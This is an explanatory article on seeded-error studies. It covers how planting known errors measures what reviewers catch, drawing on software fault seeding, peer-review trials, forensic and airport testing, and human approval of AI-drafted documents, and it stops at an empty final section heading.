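# Seeded-error studies: planting known errors to measure what reviewers catch

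## What a seeded-error study measures

A seeded-error study tests reviewers by planting known errors in a document, a computer program or a set of accounts and counting how many of them the reviewers report. Software engineers developed the method in the early 1970s, calling it error seeding, fault seeding or bebugging. Medical journals tried it on their own referees in the 1990s, and some forensic laboratories use a closely related method, sending mock evidence through their ordinary casework.

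Seeded-error studies exist because the result of an ordinary review is hard to interpret. The number of mistakes a reviewer finds depends on how many the work contains and what share of them the reviewer notices, and nobody knows either figure. If a reviewer finds six mistakes in a report, it may have contained only those six, or it may have contained thirty, of which the reviewer noticed one in five. Likewise, a reviewer who finds none may have read a clean report or missed every mistake in it.

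A second expert also misses things, so a second opinion does not settle the matter. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, a critique of the tests that firearms examiners take, Scurich and Albright (2026) distinguish marking an answer against the truth from marking it against what most of the people tested said. Only the first measures accuracy, and it needs items whose right answer somebody knows independently. Planting an error supplies that knowledge. A tester who has changed a budget figure from 4.1 million to 41 million knows the new figure is wrong without consulting a panel.

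### The terms, in one small case

A tester plants 20 errors, called *seeded errors*, in a report and records what each one is and where it is. The report probably also contains *original errors*, which were there before the tester planted any. A reviewer reads the report and sends back 25 comments.

Twelve of the comments identify seeded errors. Each counts as a *catch* because the reviewer reported or corrected the error, as judged by a rule the tester fixed before the test. The *detection rate* is the share of seeded errors caught, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Six more comments point to original errors. These are useful to the report's owner but don't count toward the detection rate, because nobody knows how many original errors the report contained. The last seven comments are *false alarms*, which object to passages that were correct.

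A study has to define what counts as a catch before anyone sees the answers, because the score can depend heavily on that definition. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases at the Houston Forensic Science Center. Examiners compared fired bullets and cartridge cases, and they never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. In about four comparisons out of ten, however, they answered "inconclusive", partly because the laboratory had deliberately included items in poor condition. The laboratory counted those answers as satisfactory, so its record was perfect. Under a rule that credited only the right answer, the same work would have scored about 60%. Either rule may be defensible.

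A detection rate also means little without a count of false alarms. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch all 20 seeded errors and be useless. This is the reason for the *clean control*, a comparable item with no seeded error. It may still contain original errors, so somebody has to check each complaint about it before counting it as a false alarm. Clean controls matter most when the reviewer gives a verdict on the whole item, because only an item that deserves to pass can reveal a reviewer who rejects everything.

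In the best-known referee trial, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent referees of the BMJ, a British medical journal, three papers with 14 seeded errors in each. After training, 92% and 84% of referees in the two trained groups recommended rejecting the second paper, against 76% of untrained referees. The trained referees also caught somewhat more of the major errors, so the training probably made them slightly better at finding errors. But every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so the trial can't show how many sound papers the trained referees would also have rejected.

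A 2023 commercial test for firearms examiners, which Scurich and Albright analyse, used the opposite arrangement. None of the four bullets in question had come from the gun in question, so every declared match was wrong. One bullet came from a visibly different type of gun, and almost no one declared it a match. For the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches. Error rates on this family of tests had generally been 1% or less.

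The remaining two terms describe what reviewers know. In an *open test*, they know that they are being tested on this item. In a *blind test*, they do not know which items are tests. The terms come from laboratories, and the Los Angeles Times explained them in a 1986 article on drug testing. An employer could run a blind test by slipping a spiked sample in with the rest or, more commonly, an open test by telling the laboratory that the sample was a test without saying which drug was in it. Reviewers in an open test are therefore still not told the answers, and reviewers in a blind test may know that the testing programme exists. The analysts in Houston, for example, know that mock cases circulate and earn a gift card for spotting one, but they cannot reliably tell which cases are mock.

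A study can be only partly blind. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) counted 901 mock cases completed between September 2015 and the end of 2018. Analysts recognised 51 of them as mock cases, so those 51 were no longer blind tests.

### Two origins with two purposes

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, set out the statistical version of the method in a 1972 report on validating computer programs. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 study for the US Air Force, credits him with first suggesting it and compares it with how wildlife specialists estimate a fish population. They add marked fish to a lake, net a sample, and see what fraction of the catch is marked. In software, a colleague inserts known errors into a program without telling the debugger how many there are or which they are.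 Mills wanted to estimate how many errors the program still contained.

Gerald Weinberg had a different reason for planting errors, which was to counter programmers' overconfidence. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, published about a year before Mills's report, he took the idea from air defence. Radar operators spent eight-hour shifts watching for unidentified aircraft that almost never came, so the surveillance system put artificial aircraft on their screens to keep them alert. Because the system controlled those aircraft, it could also measure how well each operator was doing. Weinberg proposed doing the same with code and called it "bebugging". He thought programmers would search harder if they knew that the program contained errors and that somebody else had put them there. He conceded that planted bugs would imitate real bugs less well than simulated aircraft imitate real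 ones.

So the method measured the program in one version and the person in the other. Later definitions combine these purposes. *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary from the German testing company imbus that follows an international standard, describes fault seeding as a way both to monitor how fast testers find and remove faults and to estimate how many remain.

Journal editors have used seeded errors to test reviewers. In the 1990s the BMJ inserted eight errors into a paper it was about to publish and sent the altered version to several hundred potential referees. Some did not know it was a test, including one who later wrote to Times Higher Education to say so. The editors wanted to find out how good referees' reports were, not how many errors remained in the paper.

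### Ability, conduct and remaining errors

Researchers can use a detection rate of, say, 60% to estimate how able the reviewers are, how they behave in ordinary work, or how many errors are left in the item they reviewed. The arithmetic is the same for all three, but each needs a different study design, and a study designed for one usually gives poor estimates of the others.

To measure ability, the tester puts all 20 errors into one report, gives it to many reviewers and tells them that it is a test. The scores estimate what reviewers can do when they know they are being tested. Because everyone reviews the same report, differences in score reflect differences between people, or between training methods, as in the trial by Schroter and colleagues. The errors have to range from easy to hard, because if everyone catches all of them or none of them, the scores won't separate good reviewers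 from poor ones.

Conduct is what the same people do during ordinary work with a full queue. To measure it, the tester might plant the 20 errors one at a time in 20 reports that reach the reviewer in the normal way over several months, among many reports with no seeded error. The test has to be blind, and the errors have to be spread thinly because a report with 20 mistakes does not look like ordinary work. Some of the referees in the 2004 trial searched the literature, found the published papers behind the test papers, realised that someone had added errors to the test papers, and looked harder.

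The evidence is mixed on how far routine performance falls short of ability. Hundl and colleagues describe a 1977 national study that sent American laboratories both declared test samples and blind ones that resembled routine submissions. The laboratories made more misses and more false alarms on the blind samples. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a 2025 paper on veterinary laboratories, explains how such a gap can arise. Some laboratories analyse a declared sample several times and report the average, whereas a real sample gets one analysis. Anecdotally, some stop other work and recalibrate their instruments first.

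By contrast, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans found in a 1998 trial that BMJ referees who knew they were being studied performed no differently from those who did not. Schroter and colleagues thought the effect could go either way, since scrutiny might increase a referee's effort and the artificiality of the exercise might reduce it. The stakes may explain why laboratories and referees differ, because a laboratory can lose business or accreditation over a bad result, while a volunteer referee loses nothing. If this guess is right, people whose jobs depend on the outcome would behave more like the laboratories.

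Scurich and Albright compare a proficiency test to the calibration of an instrument. Passing does not guarantee that the instrument measures accurately in the field, but failing undermines any claim that it does. The same is true of an open test, in which reviewers are told to look for errors. It would be surprising if a team that caught 30% of the errors in such a test did better unprompted, but a team that caught 95% could still do anything from excellent checking to none at all in its ordinary work.

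A seeded-error study can also estimate how many original errors remain in a report. In the small case, the reviewer caught 60% of the seeded errors and six original ones. If original errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones, the report had about ten original errors, and about four remain. For this estimate, the tester wants many seeded errors in the report being checked. The reviewer need not be typical of other reviewers, as long as the same reviewer looks for both kinds of error under the same conditions. The estimate depends on the assumption that both kinds are equally easy to catch. Cameron (2013) states this assumption in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of university teaching notes, which says that the share of seeded faults found represents the effectiveness of testing as a whole only when the seeded faults represent the real ones.

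The 1977 Air Force study assumes that every error is equally easy to find, but remarks that this "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland", where any debugger finds some errors quickly and others are hard for everyone to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this with 408 versions of 17 programs, each version containing one seeded error. The seeded errors varied widely in how hard they were to locate, and so did the original ones. This suggests that planted errors can be realistic, since they need not all be easy, but it also casts doubt on any formula that treats errors as interchangeable. The problem is smaller for a study of ability or conduct, which can report that reviewers caught 60% of errors of a stated kind and leave open what else the document contains.

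### Why AI drafts raise the question of conduct

An *AI draft* is a text, decision or program that an AI system has written for a person to approve. The *approver* is the person whose signature or click puts it into effect. For example, an official may approve letters refusing a benefit, a manager may approve a contract summary, and an engineer may approve a change to a program.

People signed documents unread long before AI, but when a junior colleague had drafted a letter, at least one person had read it, looked up the figures and could answer questions about them. With an AI draft, the approver may be the first person to see the text, and possibly the only one. Because the approver didn't write it, they don't know which figure was uncertain, which sentence went through three versions or where the source was weak. Any assurance from the signature therefore depends on how the approver checked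 the draft before signing.

A signature looks the same whether the approver checked the draft for twenty minutes or not at all. Results are also a weak guide when most drafts are good. If the *prevalence* of errors is 2%, meaning that 2 drafts in 100 contain one, an approver who signs 200 drafts a week without opening any will be right about 196 of them. The other four may bring complaints months later, or never. Weinberg's radar operators were in much the same position, because for long stretches the outcome was the same whether they watched the screen or ignored it.

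An organisation in this situation often has some evidence of ability already. It knows its approvers' qualifications and can easily set them an open test. An open test will not show whether they read drafts in their ordinary work, because an approver will read a draft marked as a test. An estimate of the errors left in one draft is also of little help when hundreds go out each week. The organisation still needs a measure of conduct. To get one, it has to place seeded errors in drafts that approvers take for ordinary work, and it needs a way to stop those drafts before they take effect.

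Even then, a missed error has more than one possible explanation. The approver may have given an *unread approval*, signing without reading the part of the draft that contained the error, or may have read the sentence carefully and seen nothing wrong. The first is a failure of conduct and the second may be a failure of ability, but they look the same in the approval log.

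## Choosing and writing the errors

A missed error is easier to interpret when the tester knows how hard it was to notice. If nine in ten careful readers notice a wrong total, an approver who passes it probably didn't look at the table, but if only two in ten notice it, the approver may have read every line. The detection rate also depends largely on the choice of errors, so it means little without a description of them. The same reviewers might catch 90% of planted wrong sums but only 20% of planted subtle flaws of method.

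### How the type of error changes the rate

An error is *major* if it could change the reader's decision and *minor* if it could not. Severity depends little on how much text the tester alters. Offutt and Hayes (1995) distinguish how a program fault changes the text from how it changes the program's behaviour, and the same distinction applies to prose, where deleting the word "not" can reverse a recommendation. Minor errors tend to lower the catch rate because reviewers notice some of them and let them pass. Few managers, for example, send a memo back over a misspelt name. The tester should report major and minor errors separately, and ask someone who uses such documents to assign the severities before the test. Small errors can also matter in combination. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000), in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, describe a simulation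 in which seeded errors considered too small to matter, even in total, distorted a company's profitability ratios.

Reviewers can find a *mechanical* error, such as a wrong sum or two swapped digits, by recalculating or comparing, but they need to know the subject to find a *conceptual* error, such as a wrong method. Missing a mechanical error therefore suggests that the reviewer did not check for it, while missing a conceptual error may also mean that the reviewer lacked the knowledge to recognize it. The mix of error types matters when a study compares people of different rank, because audit seniors and managers tend to catch different types.

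Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements, because nothing on the page looks wrong and the reviewer has to know what should be there. In *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) analysed reports of software problems and found that the errors that survived until late in development, or into use, were mostly omitted logic. This fits with reviewers and testers overlooking omissions, although programmers may also make a lot of them.

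Whether a wrong figure is too high or too low can also affect whether reviewers catch it. Auditors often write to a company's customers asking them to confirm what they owe. Caster and colleagues list five studies in which researchers seeded equal numbers of overstated and understated balances, and in all five the confirmations exposed more of the overstatements. Customers presumably object more readily to a bill that is too high. An approver who worries about overspending may likewise query an inflated cost and pass one that is too low.

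Some errors are visible on the page, such as a total that does not match its column. Others show up only when the reviewer checks a source, such as a rent that differs from the lease. Errors of the second kind usually lower the catch rate because they take an extra step to find, but they also show whether reviewers open the sources at all. Reviewers can catch them only if they have the source or can get it in the time the job normally allows.

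### Knight and Ammann's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors* (Knight and Ammann, 1985) reports the NASA-sponsored experiment with 408 faulty programs mentioned earlier, which tested whether seeded errors can be as hard to find as original errors. The experiment started with 17 Pascal programs that different people had written independently to do the same job, and seeding produced an average of 24 faulty versions of each.

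They measured difficulty by mean time to failure, the average time a program runs before it goes wrong. An error that spoils almost every run shows up at once, but one that needs an unusual combination of inputs can stay hidden through a very long test.

The experiment tested three assumptions behind the use of seeding to estimate how many errors remain. According to the summary in *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, one of them survived:

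- **Seeded errors are about as hard to find as original ones.** The results supported this, because both kinds included very hard ones.
- **All errors of a given type are equally hard to find.** This was false.
- **Errors do not interfere with one another.** This was also false, because a seeded error occasionally corrected an original one.

The support for equal difficulty does not show that any particular set of planted errors will have the same mix of easy and hard errors as the work itself. Knight and Ammann also measured difficulty by running the programs, and a fault that rarely causes a failure may still be obvious to someone reading the code.

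One wrong total in a memo may be much harder to catch than another, so the tester has to measure how hard each one is to catch separately. The tester should also check that a figure is right before altering it, since changing a wrong figure may happen to correct it.

### Later evidence on artificial faults

Most later research uses *mutants*, copies of a program in which software has made one small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus or deleting a statement. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) ran thousands of randomly assembled sets of tests on eight programs. One was a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults that its developers and users had found. On average, the tests caught about the same share of the real faults (77%) as of the mutants (75%).

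The other seven programs were small, and ten people had planted faults in them by hand, trying to be realistic. The tests caught a smaller share of these faults than of the mutants, by 22 percentage points on average. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the hand-planted faults were harder to catch than real ones, probably because the people who built that collection had discarded about 38% of the candidate faults as too easy and 18% as too hard. The evidence is thin, because only one program had real faults and it was far larger than the others, but it shows how a tester's selection of faults can shift the result.

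Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults from five Java programs. For 73% of them, a test that exposed the real fault also exposed mutants that the earlier tests had missed. For 17%, the researchers could think of no simple edit that could substitute for the real fault, most often because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used a stricter standard: a mutant had to make exactly the same tests fail as the real fault did, and for the same reasons. About 10% of 32,002 mutants met this standard, and about half of the 144 real faults had at least one mutant that did.

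*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes the coupling effect: tests sensitive enough to detect simple faults will probably detect complex ones too. Programmers can therefore tolerate a loose match between planted and real errors. There is no good reason to expect the same effect in human reviewers. For example, a reviewer who always spots swapped digits may never question a forecasting method.

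Single edits also cannot reproduce an error that spans several places. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites two studies in which half or more of real faults involved more than two places in the program. The equivalent in a memo is a wrong figure repeated in the summary, table and text. If the tester changes the figure in only one of those places, the memo contradicts itself, and a reviewer can catch the error without opening any source.

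*RTLReviewBench* (2026) provides the comparison closest to an approver's task. Twelve AI models reviewed code for computer hardware and missed 28 of 504 real bugs that AI had introduced while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 artificial bugs in the same designs. This is possibly because an artificial bug changes a single visible symbol, while an AI-written bug is surrounded by code generated to look right. The study did not test human reviewers, and both miss rates were low. But fluent text could hide an error from a human reader in the same way, so I expect crude edits to an AI draft to overstate the detection rate.

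### Taking errors from the organisation's own drafts

The simplest way to get realistic errors is to reuse real ones. An organisation that works with AI drafts can keep a log of corrections, drawn from approvers' edits, complaints and withdrawn letters. Each entry should record the wrong text, the right text and how the error was found. The tester then sorts the entries by type, picks errors at random from each type in proportion to how common that type is, and recreates them in new drafts.

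Just and colleagues built their collection of program faults in much the same way, by undoing past corrections. They began with 1,179 and kept 357, discarding those they could not reproduce or could not separate from other changes. An office log will probably lose a similar share of its entries.

A log is also biased because it contains only errors that somebody noticed, and careful sampling from the log can't correct this. Caster and colleagues criticize research on accounting errors for the same reason: most of it relied on errors that auditors had detected and assumed that the undetected ones were similar. A test built from such a log will tend to be too easy. To reduce the bias, someone can recheck a random sample of approved drafts line by line against the sources and add any errors they find.

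If the log is short, the tester has to write errors of the kinds that AI drafts are known to contain. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, lists invented and mismatched citations, overstatement and lost uncertainty. An invented citation needs a plausible author, title and year, and the tester has to search for it to confirm that no such work exists. A mismatched citation names a real source that does not support the claim, so the reviewer has to open the source to catch it. Lavinda cites a 2023 sample of 115 medical references from ChatGPT, of which 7% were both authentic and accurate. Models have changed too much since then for testers to use that figure to decide how many invented citations to plant today.

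A plausible wrong figure should be one that an ordinary slip could produce, such as last year's cost in place of this year's. To create a dropped condition, the tester finds a sentence in the source that contains "if", "only" or "until", removes the condition and edits the rest so it reads naturally.

An AI model can also write the errors, as one did for FLAWS, a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers. Someone then has to check the errors it wrote. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined 65 AI-written program faults that a set of tests had missed. Forty-nine were serious, but nine were not faults at all.

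### Checking and piloting the set

Before any reviewer sees the errors, a second person should confirm that each planted error is actually an error and that the reviewer could prove it. In *RTLReviewBench*, most of the models at first seemed to miss 30% to 50% of one group of bugs. All of those apparent misses came from three items with a faulty answer key. After the researchers removed those items, nine of the twelve models missed nothing in the group.

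The second person should also trace what the error affects. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) found that in tests of small units of a program, the effects of artificial faults disappeared before reaching the output much more often than those of real faults. Similarly, a planted wrong figure may look serious but not affect the memo's conclusion.

Next, the tester runs a pilot with careful readers who will not take part in the study. The tester gives them the document, the sources and plenty of time, and tells them that the document contains errors. The share of readers who catch an error is its pilot catch rate. If nobody catches an error, it may be unfair or not really an error, and the tester should look at it again. With 20 readers, these rates are precise enough to tell an easy error from a hard one, but an observed 50% is compatible with a true rate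 anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

Dropping very easy and very hard errors helps a study that compares reviewers but spoils one meant to represent ordinary errors, for the reason Andrews and colleagues found.

Clean controls need the same care. Lavinda's design pairs a verified case with a copy in which exactly one fact differs, so that any difference in the response must come from that fact. But three of the five altered cases in her trial changed something else as well. The verified case was worth including because the AI model under test got its calculation right and still raised speculative doubts about it. In *RTLReviewBench*, rejecting correct designs was a bigger problem than missing bugs.

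### A worked example: the budget memo

Suppose a city's library service uses AI to draft a 12-page memo asking the finance committee for next year's budget. The approver has the service's accounts, a grant letter and a consultant's report. The tester counts an error as major if it could change the committee's decision or the sum it approves. The tester then pilots eight errors on 20 careful readers. All the figures are invented.

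| Seeded error | Type | Severity | Evidence that exposes it | Pilot catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 2: total of $8.7 million, though the lines add up to $8.4 million | Mechanical, false statement | Major | The table itself | 90% |
| Page 3: visits "up 12%", from 410,000 to 437,000 (the rise is 7%) | Mechanical, false statement | Minor | The two figures beside it | 55% |
| Page 4: last year's overspend given as $140,000 instead of $410,000 | Mechanical, false statement | Major | The accounts | 65% |
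| Page 5: a survey that does not exist, cited for a remark on reading habits | Mechanical, false statement | Minor | A search for the title | 30% |
| Page 6: a $500,000 grant, without the condition that the city match it | Conceptual, omission | Major | The grant letter | 35% |
| Page 8: permanent posts funded from the sale of a building | Conceptual, false statement | Major | Page 8, which states both facts | 45% |
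| Page 10: savings of "$200,000", where the consultant estimated $50,000 to $200,000 | Conceptual, false statement | Major | The consultant's report | 25% |
| Page 11: five affected branches listed, though page 1 gives six | Mechanical, omission | Minor | Page 1 | 60% |

The pilot readers caught 51% of the errors overall. They caught 63% of the four visible in the memo and 39% of the four that require a source or a search, so they would have scored much higher on a set with only errors visible in the memo. The 51% is a more sensible benchmark for approvers than 100%. If approvers later catch 40% under the same conditions, they are about eleven points below careful readers.

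The tester can create controls by making two versions of the memo. One contains the wrong total, the invented survey, the missing grant condition and the permanent posts. The other contains the remaining four errors. The versions are almost equally hard, with average pilot rates of 50% and 51%, and each has two errors that are visible in the memo and two that are not. Half the reviewers get each version, so for each altered passage, the other half see the correct form, and the tester can count how many of those reviewers object to it. A third version with none of the eight errors shows how many reviewers would send back a memo that deserved approval.

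## Planting errors in live work and taking them out again

If the seeded errors in a test of how reviewers normally work are too frequent or too easy to recognise as tests, reviewers will catch more of them than they would in ordinary work. If a reviewer misses one and nobody removes it, the organisation will send out work containing an error it planted. So the tester has to decide beforehand how often to plant errors, what to tell the reviewers, and how to stop a missed error from taking effect.

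### How often to plant

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A 2025 paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, baggage X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions.

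The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

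The two readings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists also knew that the second one was an experiment. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, since real patients seemed to be at stake only in the clinic. Whatever the cause, a test in which half the items contain an error, and everyone knows it, makes approvers look better than they are in ordinary work.

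Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell a target from its surroundings, but a large effect, about 1.8 standard deviations, on how much evidence they wanted before reporting one. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated that figure. On this account, an approver who expects clean drafts would notice an odd number but decide it is probably fine. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead blame lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

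Nearly all of this research tests how people find objects in images, so it may apply only partly to reading. The effect also does not appear in every image task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which approvers seldom learn. The 7% and 30% in the original experiment therefore cannot be used to predict how many errors an approver will miss.

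How often each kind of error appears may matter, as well as the total number of errors. In a phone game about airport screening, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, an approver might watch for wrong dates, which turn up every week, but never think to check whether a cited report exists. If the tester plants citations to ten invented reports in a month, approvers will learn to check for them.

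In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of learning in the laboratory. Students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target, and the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with known targets. The extra displays helped students find more of the ordinary targets, but the benefit depended largely on how closely these resembled the planted ones. Seeding can therefore change how people review while it is being used to measure them. Whether it improves or distorts review over time is a separate question.

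The right seeding rate depends on how much work the approver reviews. If an approver signs 200 drafts a week and 2% of them, or four, contain an original error, one seeded error a week raises the prevalence to 2.5%. The approver is unlikely to notice that increase, and the seeded errors give about 50 results in a year. Ten a week would give 50 results in five weeks but raise the prevalence to 7%. An approver who signs only 20 drafts a month is harder to test, because even one seeded error a month would raise the prevalence from 2% to 7% and produce only 12 results in a year. For approvers with so few drafts, it is better to plant errors less often and pool the results of the whole team.

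The tester should choose the dates and drafts at random, since approvers will soon notice an error that arrives every Monday. The tester should also report the prevalence with and without the seeded errors next to the detection rate.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports run the largest seeding programme in live work. Few airport screeners ever see a real bomb, so many countries require *threat image projection*, in which software adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* describes the approved library of weapon images used in Britain.

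The bag goes through the machine as usual, and the software merges a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of the bag. The screener has a limited time to report a threat. Hofer and Schwaninger, psychologists at the University of Zurich, describe three messages the screener may then receive. A screener who reports the planted weapon learns that it was a test, and one who runs out of time learns that they missed a test image. A screener who reports a threat when the software has planted nothing learns that it wasn't a test, and must treat the threat as possibly real. In the version that American airports were introducing in 2000, a miss also stopped the conveyor belt, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

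The software logs every response. Managers at American airports review the results monthly and send screeners who fall below a target for more training, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report on the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The planted images also keep screeners alert, as Weinberg's simulated aircraft did for radar operators.

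Because the weapon exists only on the screen, a missed test image puts nobody in danger, but the image may not look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images from a European airport. They judged that about 34% contained a visible fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was mostly with loose items in trays, where 65% of the images looked wrong, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags.

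Screeners at that airport detected 88% of test images in their ordinary work. This probably overstates how many real weapons they would detect, because the programme makes weapons appear more often and some of the images are recognisable as tests. The detection rate also depends on which images are used. According to GAO, the TSA may replace images that nearly everyone identifies with harder ones, and re-examine those that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult. A change in the average detection rate from one year to the next may therefore reflect changes in the set of images rather than in screeners' performance.

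### What reviewers know

The classic evidence that open tests overstate accuracy comes from drug-testing laboratories. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) reports how the US Centers for Disease Control tested 13 laboratories that analysed urine for 262 methadone clinics. The laboratories knew that some of the samples were tests, but others arrived through the clinics disguised as patient samples. On these blind samples, the laboratories' miss rates ranged from 11% to 94% for barbiturates and from 0% to 100% for cocaine. One laboratory had a false-alarm rate of 66% for methadone. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

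Analytical methods have improved since 1985, so these rates are a poor guide to laboratories today, but laboratories still have an incentive to take special care with test samples. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, note that American clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those of patients or face sanctions. They cite this rule and threat image projection as precedents for planting flaws in the work of AI agents to see whether staff at AI companies catch them. They add that such tests plausibly overstate how often reviewers catch flaws in practice, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The laboratory rule is a weak precedent for a blind test, since withholding the answer does not hide that a sample is a test.

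The Houston Forensic Science Center has shown that tests can stay blind for years. Its quality staff submit mock cases by the same route as real evidence, so the tests cover the handling of the evidence as well as the analysis. Analysts recognised 51 mock cases, only about 6% of the total. The true share may be higher, because the count leaves out cases that analysts suspected but did not report. The laboratory's gift cards give analysts a reason to report their suspicions, but also to look for signs of a test instead of examining the evidence. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise the same concern about screeners who learn to spot badly projected images.

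The approval screen for AI drafts could include a "suspected test" button. Pressing it would earn no reward and would not count as a catch, and the approver would still have to say what was wrong with the draft. The tester could then report the detection rate with and without the suspected tests.

The people who run a test can also give it away. The TSA had local staff recruit role players to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and officials said screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. The officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was difficult to find role players the screeners would not recognise. A leak is the most likely explanation but is not confirmed, because the scores are classified and the TSA was still looking for the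 cause. The gap between the two sets of results narrowed after headquarters discussed them with local managers.

In an office, an approver may recognize a test if the version history shows that somebody edited an AI draft before it reached them, or if the draft arrives at an unusual hour from an unfamiliar account. The tester should therefore plant the error before the draft enters the approver's queue and check what the approver can see on screen, including the list of recent edits.

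### Notice and consent

Telling reviewers that tests occur does not necessarily reveal which cases are tests. The hospital's ethics board reviewed the study by Evans and colleagues, and all 14 radiologists gave written consent, yet none reported recognising a planted case.

Advance notice has some cost to accuracy, because people may read more carefully for a while after hearing it. The tester can reduce this by waiting several weeks before planting the first error. The notice should state what kinds of work the tests cover, how long they will run, who will see individual results and whether those results can affect anyone's job. For example:

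> Between March and December, a few of the drafts you approve will contain errors we have planted. We will stop these drafts before they go out. We will report results for the whole team and will not use them in appraisals.

Employees can't refuse their employer as freely as volunteers can refuse a researcher, so a signed consent form is weaker evidence that they agreed freely. Clear limits on how managers use the results protect staff better than a consent form does.

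The best-known test of reviewers without warning involved the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers and every Android phone. Anyone can propose a change to the kernel, called a patch, and developers known as maintainers decide whether to accept it. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent maintainers a handful of small patches under invented names. The patches appeared to fix minor problems but were meant to introduce security flaws. Wu and Lu called them "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to the code).

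The researchers planned to keep the flawed patches out of the kernel. When a maintainer approved one by email, the researchers would point out the flaw and supply a correct version before anyone added the patch. But they had not asked the maintainers or the project's leaders for permission. They did not go to the university's ethics board until after the experiment, because they had not thought of it as research on people. The board agreed with them, although the purpose of the experiment was to see what the maintainers would do.

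In April 2021 a student in the same research group sent new patches that he said came from a bug-finding program. The maintainers found the patches worthless and suspected a second experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wrote that "our community does not appreciate being experimented on", banned contributions from the university and began removing its earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

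The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board then oversaw a review of 435 commits from the university. Most were sound, but 39 still needed correction. The board found that maintainers had rejected or ignored every flawed patch from the 2020 experiment. They had accepted one patch, which was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code and failed to plant a flaw.

The experiment apparently put no deliberate flaw into the kernel, but it still did a lot of damage. Volunteers spent weeks rechecking honest work because they no longer trusted its source. Nobody independent held a list of the planted patches, so the maintainers couldn't easily tell a test from an ordinary mistake. The project's leaders could have settled the matter in an afternoon if they had agreed to a test, told maintainers it would happen sometime that year, and kept such a list. Notifying thousands of volunteers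 would have been awkward, and some would have objected. An employer has less excuse for not giving notice, since it knows its approvers and can write to all of them.

### Taking the errors out again

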